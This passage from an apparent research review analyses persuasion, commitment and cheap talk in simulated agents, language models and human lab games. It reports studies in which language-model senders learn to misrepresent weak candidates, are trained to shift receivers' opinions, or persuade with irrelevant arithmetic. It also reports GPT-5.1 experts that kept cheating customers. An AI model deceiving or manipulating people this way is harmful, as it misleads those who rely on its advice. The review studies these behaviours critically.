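| 60° | 11.00 | 49.35 | 43.29 | 18.16 |
| 90° | −6.26 | 47.67 | 35.34 | −3.42 |
| 180° | −6.22 | −35.38 | 31.83 | −74.83 |
| Receiver alone | −20.81 | | 11.69 | |

(The rewards fit a penalty of 0.05 for each of 500 steps on which the receiver collects nothing. On that basis, a receiver acting alone finds about 4 apples with poor sight and 35 with good sight.)

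Between 0° and 90°, the conflict of interest mainly lowers the receiver's earnings when the receiver sees poorly, and mainly the sender's when the receiver sees well. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the navigator earned less when the helmsman saw more. The simulations also measure how this effect grows with the conflict.

The formula for p explains part of this pattern. When the receiver has poor sight, even advice that serves only the sender is better than none, because a receiver heading for a diamond comes across more apples than one moving at random. At 90° such advice leaves the receiver with about −6 instead of −21, so the lowest acceptable p is 0, which the sender typically chose. A receiver with good sight can get 11.69 without advice. Taking R₁ as 54 and R₂ as −6, the sender must offer it a p of at least 0.3.

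But the formula greatly underestimates what a receiver with good sight can get. At 45°, self-serving advice is worth about 33 to an obedient receiver, well above 11.69, so the sender should be able to set p to 0 and earn about 50, as it does when the receiver's sight is poor. Instead, the sender earned 32.20 and the receiver earned 46.59. The likely reason is that the receiver can use advice selectively, going straight for any apple it sees and taking advice only when none is in view. It then ignores much of the self-serving advice, which gives the sender a reason to offer better advice. For angles below 90°, the sender did choose higher values of p when the receiver saw more.

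At 180° with good sight, the sender would probably have done better to say nothing. A receiver that found 35 apples alone would leave the sender with about −58, instead of the −74.83 it got by giving advice. However, the sender can only mix two kinds of useful directions. It cannot stay silent, or babble by sending random signals as a sender in a Markov signaling game could.

### Charging for advice

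In the version with payments, the sender also announces a share c of the receiver's reward that it will take. If the receiver accepts, it keeps the remaining 1 − c. If it refuses, it gets no advice for that episode.

A payment can make honest advice profitable. Let S₁ be the sender's return from advice that is best for the receiver and S₂ its return from advice that is best for itself, both before any payment. Raising p from 0 to 1 costs the sender S₂ − S₁ and earns it an extra c · (R₁ − R₂) in payments. Honesty therefore pays if

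c > (S₂ − S₁) / (R₁ − R₂)

In the letter game, this threshold is (1 − 1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1, so no share below 1 makes honesty the better choice. The professor used much the same scheme as before and earned 0.55 instead of 0.54, while the recruiter's average fell from 0.06 to 0.02. On the grid, the threshold at 60° is about 0.7, based on the averages in the signaling experiment. At 90° it is again 1, because apples are worth as much to the receiver as diamonds are to the sender.

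The sender can charge only so much before the receiver does better alone. Sreenivas and Larson's derivation omits this limit because it sets the value of acting alone to zero, but the limit appears in the simulations. A receiver with good sight gets about 54 from fully honest advice and 11.69 alone, so it should refuse to give up more than 78 percent of its reward. The sender could choose c only in steps of 0.2, and when interests were reasonably well aligned it learned to offer p = 1 at c = 0.6, the highest charge below that limit. A receiver with poor sight does so badly alone that it should accept any charge, and the sender charged 0.8 or more.

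The table compares average rewards without and with payments.

| Conflict and sight | Receiver | Sender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0°, poor | 53.72 → 6.31 | 53.72 → 78.49 |
| 45°, poor | 33.24 → 5.52 | 49.54 → 69.26 |
| 90°, poor | −6.26 → −3.42 | 47.67 → 34.78 |
| 0°, good | 53.67 → 20.13 | 53.67 → 80.95 |
| 45°, good | 46.59 → 20.78 | 32.20 → 56.67 |
| 90°, good | 35.34 → 20.15 | −3.42 → 6.47 |

Even when the agents' interests are fully aligned, a receiver with poor sight loses most of its reward to the sender. It still ends up with 6.31, much better than the −20.81 it would get alone.

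Sreenivas and Larson conclude that the sender learns to use contracts to raise its reward, which is true in 11 of the 12 combinations of angle and sight they tested. The exception is 90° with poor sight, where the sender's reward fell by 13, more than variation between trials can explain. The receiver collected 49 diamonds per episode instead of 69, which lowered the sender's reward by about 20, and payments offset only about 7 of that. The sender could have kept its earlier reward by announcing p = 0 and charging nothing, so the loss came from its failure to learn its best offer, not from the contract itself. It may have failed because it had 36 combinations of p and c to try instead of six values of p.

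Payments only move reward between the agents, so they cannot change the total directly, but the total fell in all 12 combinations. At 0° with poor sight, it fell from 107 to 85, as the receiver collected 64 apples instead of 75. Receivers may have refused some offers and gone without advice. A receiver that gives up nearly all of its reward also has little reason to learn to collect apples efficiently.

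The benefit to the sender also depends on how badly the receiver does alone. In an appendix, Sreenivas and Larson gave the receiver a better search method, which raised its reward without advice to −11.09 with poor sight and 22.33 with good sight. In their results, contracts then lowered the sender's reward in 6 of the 12 combinations, although they describe the sender's gains as less pronounced. At 0° with poor sight, the receiver now kept 24.91 instead of 6.31.

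### What the design leaves out

These simulations cannot show whether learning can replace commitment, because the sender is always bound by its announcement and the receiver knows what that announcement is. A comparison run in which the sender could depart from its announcement would test this. The grid sender also already knows the best policy for each agent, so it only has to learn p, and c if it can charge, whereas a sender in a Markov signaling game has to learn what to signal in every state.

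In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) let agents learn whether to make a promise. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and in several harder games the agents earned more reward than those trained with comparison methods. But the agents promise actions rather than signaling schemes, and they cannot break a promise because the environment enforces it.

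Sreenivas and Larson's sender learns by trial and error which p gives it the highest reward against a receiver with a given range of sight. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a related problem theoretically. Its sender does not know how the receiver's private information depends on the state, so it publicly commits to a new scheme in each round and learns from the receiver's responses.

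#### Markets for information

Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that AI agents could get around this problem, known as Arrow's paradox, by committing to forget what they inspect if they don't buy it. Sreenivas and Larson's contract avoids it differently because the receiver knows p before accepting and pays only out of the rewards that follow.

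Much of the theory, including *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012), is about how a seller can earn the most revenue. Sreenivas and Larson's sender also cares what the buyer does with the information, as does the seller in *Selling Information while Being an Interested Party* (2023). *Learning to Price with Persuasion* (Balcan, Pagare and Singh, 2026) studies a seller who must learn to set prices and a signaling scheme together without knowing what buyers believe about their own tastes. It gives an efficient algorithm whose revenue comes as close as desired to the maximum.

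Prices can also remove the sender's reason to mislead, even if the sender hasn't committed to a signaling scheme. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market in which experts diagnose a customer's problem and then treat it. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and a minor one 2. If customers can verify which treatment they got, prices of 7 and 3 earn the expert a profit of 1 either way, so the expert gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. Customers should therefore look for experts whose prices give the same profit on both treatments.

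OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both the customers and the experts in the simulation. The customers focused mainly on low prices. Over 16 rounds most of them learned to enter the market, but the experts kept cheating them unless instructed to care about others' payoffs. Letting customers verify the treatment did not improve on a market without rules.

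## Experiments with language models and people as senders and receivers

Unlike the learners in the simulations, language models and people already share a language and have ideas about fairness. They can therefore understand an announced scheme at once, but they may refuse one that seems too greedy.

### The advantage of proposing first

In one-shot persuasion, the professor both knows more than the recruiter and proposes the scheme. *Information Bargaining*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues, separates these two advantages. It compares persuasion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 coins and both get nothing if the other refuses. A rational responder accepts a single coin, so the proposer keeps 99. Both sides also get nothing if the recruiter ignores the letters, so the recruiter should accept any scheme that offers even a small gain.

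If the recruiter can also commit, and goes first, it can announce that it will follow the letters only if the professor's scheme gives the recruiter 1/3 per student, and ignore them otherwise. The professor must then choose between honest letters, which give it 1/3, and no hires. It would get 2/3 by proposing first, so going first is worth 1/3 to the professor. The professor's knowledge is worth the other 1/3, because without it the recruiter would hire nobody.

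If neither side goes first, both announce their policies at the same time and revise them until they stop changing. Lin, Zhu and colleagues call the result a joint commitment. They leave open how the two sides revise, so the definition alone does not select an outcome. One way to select an outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over babbling. In the letter game this product is

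(1 + 2q)/3 · (1 − 2q)/3 = (1 − 4q²)/9

It is largest at q = 0, so the solution is full honesty. Patient players who take turns making offers also end up close to an even split, which again means honest letters.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues call two-sided commitment the weaker assumption because it includes one-sided commitment as a special case. But with learning agents that cannot make promises, it is harder to get commitment from both sides than from one.

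### Bargaining between copies of a model

To test these ideas, Lin, Zhu and colleagues had language models play both roles in 87 settings, with 12 runs of each. The prompt described each model as a self-interested, rational player and gave it the rules and payoffs. Five models took part. In settings with a known solution, the correlation between results and theory was 0.89 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. The other three models, which were not trained to reason at length before answering, reached only 0.28 to 0.49, so the main test used just o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

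Only six settings concern long-term persuasion. The professor always proposes in three, while in the others a coin toss decides who proposes first and the roles switch after each refusal. The table gives o3's average payoff when its offer ended the bargaining, out of a maximum of 0.67.

| Version of the game | Professor always proposes | Proposer alternates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract numbers | 0.66 | 0.49 |
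| Grading students | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Selling products | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Lin, Zhu and colleagues predicted 2/3 for the middle column and 1/3 for the right one. They report a correlation of 0.94 between prediction and outcome. But the predictions take only two values, so the correlation mostly reflects the higher payoffs in the middle column.

The paper also reports that 10 of 12 runs with alternating proposers ended near 0.33 and the other two near 0.66. These would average about 0.39, which fits the paper's results for plain bargaining (0.40) but not those for persuasion. The persuasion average of 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.17, implies that about half the runs ended near 0.33 and half near 0.66.

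The coin toss would produce this pattern if whoever proposed first got the outcome they preferred. A professor who starts can get 0.66, and a recruiter who starts can get at most 0.33. The right to make a counteroffer seems to have made little difference. o3 averaged 0.45 over six versions in which the same coin toss decided who made a single offer, and 0.44 over the three alternating versions in the table. Only the product-selling version came close to the predicted 1/3.

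In one published run with alternating proposers, the professor offered q = 0.499, which leaves the recruiter 0.0007 per student, and the recruiter accepted immediately. Bargaining had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, so if the recruiter had refused, it would have had a 90 percent chance of making the next offer. It could then have demanded honest letters, which are worth 1/3 per student to it, so refusing was worth 0.9 · 1/3 = 0.30. A professor who anticipated this would have offered the recruiter 0.30 from the start, which means q = 0.05.

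#### Equilibrium or training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues use the models to find equilibria. When theory already has an answer, a model that reaches it has either solved the problem or remembered the solution. The ultimatum game and the letter game are standard examples, and the prompt even described the recruiter's two main options, ignoring the letters and responding optimally to them. When theory has no agreed answer, the models' choices are evidence of an equilibrium only if neither player could gain by choosing differently. That condition failed for the recruiter that accepted 0.0007, which could have gained a great deal.

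The models also responded to details that should not matter under the theory. In one-shot bargaining, o3 reached agreement in all 192 runs when told that the players would never meet again, but in only 76 percent of runs when told that they might meet again in the same roles. Lin, Zhu and colleagues' analysis predicts agreement in both cases. The refusals could be a sensible attempt to get better offers later, or o3 could have picked up the habit from human writing about fairness. The payoffs do not distinguish these explanations, so the experiment is better evidence about how o3 plays than about how perfectly rational players would.

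### Persuasion in ordinary language

A real letter of recommendation contains more than a 0 or a 1. In three studies, language models write full messages to other models. The studies differ mainly in how the receiver learns about the sender's scheme.

#### A scheme in the receiver's prompt

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the professor a written description of a student and had it write a letter. The recruiter read the letter and decided whether to hire the student. The paper also adapts Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example and a game in which police tell drivers about their patrols.

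The training searches for better instructions, such as what tone the professor should take, and leaves the models' weights unchanged. Each player has a pool of instructions. An algorithm estimates the payoffs for every pairing, finds an equilibrium mix and asks a language model for new instructions that would do better against the other player's mix. The search stops when neither pool gains new instructions. To represent commitment, Li and colleagues put the main parts of the professor's instructions into the recruiter's prompt. They also penalize the professor for violating the obedience constraints.

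When a separate model reduced each letter to "recommend" or "do not recommend", the agents came close to the theoretical solutions. After ten rounds of search, the players' possible gain from switching to their best responses had fallen to about 0.1. The results were slightly worse with unrestricted letters. In both cases, the professor learned to describe strong students accurately and misrepresent some weak ones.

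Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the obedience constraints greatly changed how often the professor lied, while removing commitment had little effect. They suggest that the professor learns to protect its reputation. A simpler explanation is that the search keeps adapting the recruiter's instructions to the professor's letters, so the recruiter can learn how much to trust them without an announcement. The penalty also remains in place, as it did for the simulated professor who learned to write useful letters without making a promise.

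The models' earlier training also affected the results. The professor's honesty about strong students rose, fell and rose again during the search. When Li and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 without safety training, these swings disappeared, but the professor no longer always became fully honest about strong students. They conclude that safety training caused both the swings and the greater honesty, although the two models may differ in other ways. In theory, a self-interested professor has no reason to hide that a student is strong, so some of the honesty that looks like equilibrium play may come from safety training instead.

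In a longer version, the same recruiter played for five steps and saw the history. The professor started out fairly honest, then learned that lying benefited it, but lied less once the recruiter retaliated and ended up lying relatively rarely. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining and see it as a sign that the receiver has to accept a scheme before the sender's commitment has any effect.

#### A scheme in the message itself

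He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, object that real listeners rarely know a speaker's scheme in advance, so their sender explains its scheme in its message. For example, a car dealer might tell a buyer to assume that a dealer with a bad car lies about it 80 percent of the time. If half of all cars are good and the dealer always praises good ones, a buyer who believes this will think a praised car is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56 percent.

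He and colleagues compared two ordinary styles of persuasion with two versions of this method, one that shows the calculation and one that makes the same argument in everyday language. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the receiver accepted, averaged over several receiving models. The sender either got the probabilities and payoffs from the experimenters or had to work them out from the story.

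| Sender and information | With calculation | Everyday language | Simple appeal | Strong rhetoric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, numbers given | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, numbers given | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, story only | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, story only | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

These are large effects, especially in the upper two rows, but Bayesian reasoning explains only part of them. He and colleagues used the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare messages containing correct calculations, incorrect calculations, and similar-looking calculations irrelevant to the decision. Receivers that knew the theory of persuasion accepted 80 percent of the correct messages, 56 percent of the incorrect ones and 75 percent of the irrelevant ones. Since irrelevant arithmetic worked almost as well as correct arithmetic, much of the effect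 probably comes from the impression of authority that numbers give.

When He and colleagues tripled the receiver's loss from a bad choice, the success rate of messages with calculations fell from 96 to 31 percent, while the rate for messages in everyday language fell only from 58 to 50 percent. A careful receiver should become harder to persuade when it has more to lose, but He and colleagues count the smaller drop as robustness.

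The sender in this method also has no real commitment, because it sees the state before it writes and nothing makes it follow the scheme it describes. A dealer with a bad car could give the same speech as an honest one, or claim to lie only 10 percent of the time. The stated scheme is therefore itself cheap talk, and a rational buyer would have no more reason to believe it than the praise for the car. The high success rates show that current models often accept such statements, but they don't show that stating a scheme can replace committing to it.

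He and colleagues also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers preferred the messages with a stated scheme 63 percent of the time. However, they judged the messages as observers and had nothing to lose if a message was misleading.

#### No announced scheme

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses Bayesian persuasion to define its measure of success, but the receiver never learns the sender's scheme. The sender argues for a claim from an online debate, and the receiver rates the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender's gain is the average increase in this rating over 475 cases.

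Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with reinforcement learning, using these gains as the reward. The table shows the gains against Llama-3.1-8B, the receiver used in training.

| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
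| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's gain over three rounds. Its gain also rose against other receivers, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to as much as 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model was still far behind DeepSeek-R1.

The choice of receiver mattered even more than the choice of sender. With a single message, the untrained small model gained 1.21 points against Mistral-7B, while DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.23 against Llama-3.1-8B. A high score may therefore be due more to the receiver's gullibility than to the sender's skill.

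If a receiver understands the sender's scheme and applies Bayes' rule, its beliefs average out to the prior. If it then reports the whole number closest to its average belief on the seven-point scale, rounding could raise its average answer by at most 1 point. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 1.27 exceeds this limit, so unless the receivers started out systematically too skeptical, they failed to account for the sender arguing for one side.

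The receiver also stays fixed during training. It never finds out whether the sender misled it and cannot learn to distrust it. This avoids what happened in the unconstrained letter game, where the recruiter was also learning and communication ended because trust collapsed. Cheng and You show that a model can learn to influence a receiver that does not adapt, but not that the influence would last if the receiver did adapt.

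### Binding and non-binding announcements between people

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with people that varied the level of commitment. The game is almost the same as the letter game. A computer draws one ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its color, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a strong student, and a guess of red to a hire.

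The sender first announces a plan, which gives the probability of each message for each color. The sender then learns the color and can secretly choose a different message. The receiver knows the plan and the probability that the message came from it. This probability, ρ, measures how binding the plan is, and was 20, 80 or 100 percent.

A sender who can revise the message will always say "red", so at least a share 1 − ρ of blue balls will be reported as red, where ρ is the probability that the sender's promise binds. The receiver should trust "red" only if at most half of blue balls are reported that way. In theory, a sender whose promise binds half the time can therefore do as well as one with full commitment. If the promise binds 80 percent of the time, the sender compensates for the dishonest revisions by planning to lie about only 3/8 of blue balls, which makes the total share 0.8 · 3/8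 + 0.2 = 1/2. At 20 percent, no plan can make the messages credible.

In half of the treatments, senders could say anything. In the rest, they could only tell the truth or stay silent, which should reverse the effect of commitment. Without commitment, a sender with a red ball would always show it, so silence would reveal a blue ball. With full commitment, the sender should never show a red ball and should reveal half of the blue ones, which makes silence the persuasive message.

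The experiment had 384 participants, who kept the same role for 25 paid rounds but changed partners at random. The table uses figures from slides that Fréchette and colleagues presented in 2017, so the published values may differ. It gives the correlation between the ball's color and the receiver's guess, which is 1 if every guess is right and 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the color. The right column shows what the correlation would be if receivers applied Bayes' rule to the senders' actual choices.

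| Messages allowed | Plan binds | Theory | Actual guesses | With Bayesian receivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Anything | 80% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Anything | 100% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Truth or silence | 20% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Truth or silence | 80% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Truth or silence | 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The correlations moved in the predicted directions, but by much less than predicted. When senders could say anything, more binding plans raised the correlation by 0.12, compared with a predicted 0.50. When senders had to tell the truth or stay silent, more binding plans lowered it by 0.13, compared with a predicted 0.50.

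Senders and receivers both contributed to the shortfall. With full commitment and free choice of messages, senders said "red" for 44 percent of blue balls, close to the ideal 50 percent. But they said it for only 74 percent of red balls, when they should have said it every time. Averaged over all senders, the probability that a ball was red after a message of "red" was therefore 0.74 / (0.74 + 2 · 0.44), or 46 percent, just too low to justify guessing red.

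The receivers responded to how informative the plans were, but not strongly enough. They also reacted to the words themselves. At the same posterior belief, the message "blue" made them about 15 percentage points less likely to guess red. When plans bound only 20 percent of the time, receivers still guessed red after 37 percent of "red" messages, though they should have ignored those messages.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders act as if their plans did not bind them. For example, when senders were fully committed to their plans and could only tell the truth or stay silent, about a third of plans nearly always showed red balls and usually hid blue ones, as a sender without commitment would.

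In another treatment, receivers should guess red only if they believe it is at least 75 percent likely, up from 50 percent. A sender following the best plan then lies about only one blue ball in six. Senders became somewhat more informative, which raised the correlation for Bayesian receivers from 0.34 to 0.45, but the correlation for actual guesses stayed at about 0.20.

Still, the experiment gives the clearest evidence here that people communicate more informatively when they are bound to their plans. When the plan bound 80 percent of the time, the announced plans were informative, with a correlation of 0.43 for Bayesian receivers, compared with 0 for the secret revisions. People who had announced a useful plan abandoned it once they could do so secretly. Partners also changed at random, which kept people from building a reputation, so the results do not cover long relationships.

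### Testing a state that changes with the receiver's actions

The receiver's action affects the next state in a Markov signaling game, but not in any of these five experiments. They are therefore relevant to commitment and trust rather than to how signals affect later states.

| Experiment | How the receiver learns the scheme | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin, Zhu and colleagues | From an enforced agreement | Several offers, then no further decisions |
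| Li and colleagues | From its prompt or the history of play | One letter, or five steps with one receiver |
| He and colleagues | From the sender's unverified statement | Mostly one message |
| Cheng and You | Nobody tells it | One message, or three rounds about one claim |
| Fréchette and colleagues | From a plan that binds with a known probability | 25 rounds with changing partners |

Li and colleagues' five-step version comes closest to a Markov signaling game because it keeps the same receiver throughout. However, hiring one student or convicting one defendant has no obvious effect on the next case. The receiver also remembers past letters, which gives it a way to punish lies that the receiver in Lin and colleagues' original model lacks.

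The letter game that ends after one weak hire would be a simple test for both people and language models. If the game otherwise continued with probability 0.9 after each student, honest letters would be an equilibrium without any promise. They would not be an equilibrium in the ordinary letter game with the same chance of continuing if each student met a new recruiter who knew nothing of the past. Comparing honesty in the two games would show whether senders consider how their signals affect later states.
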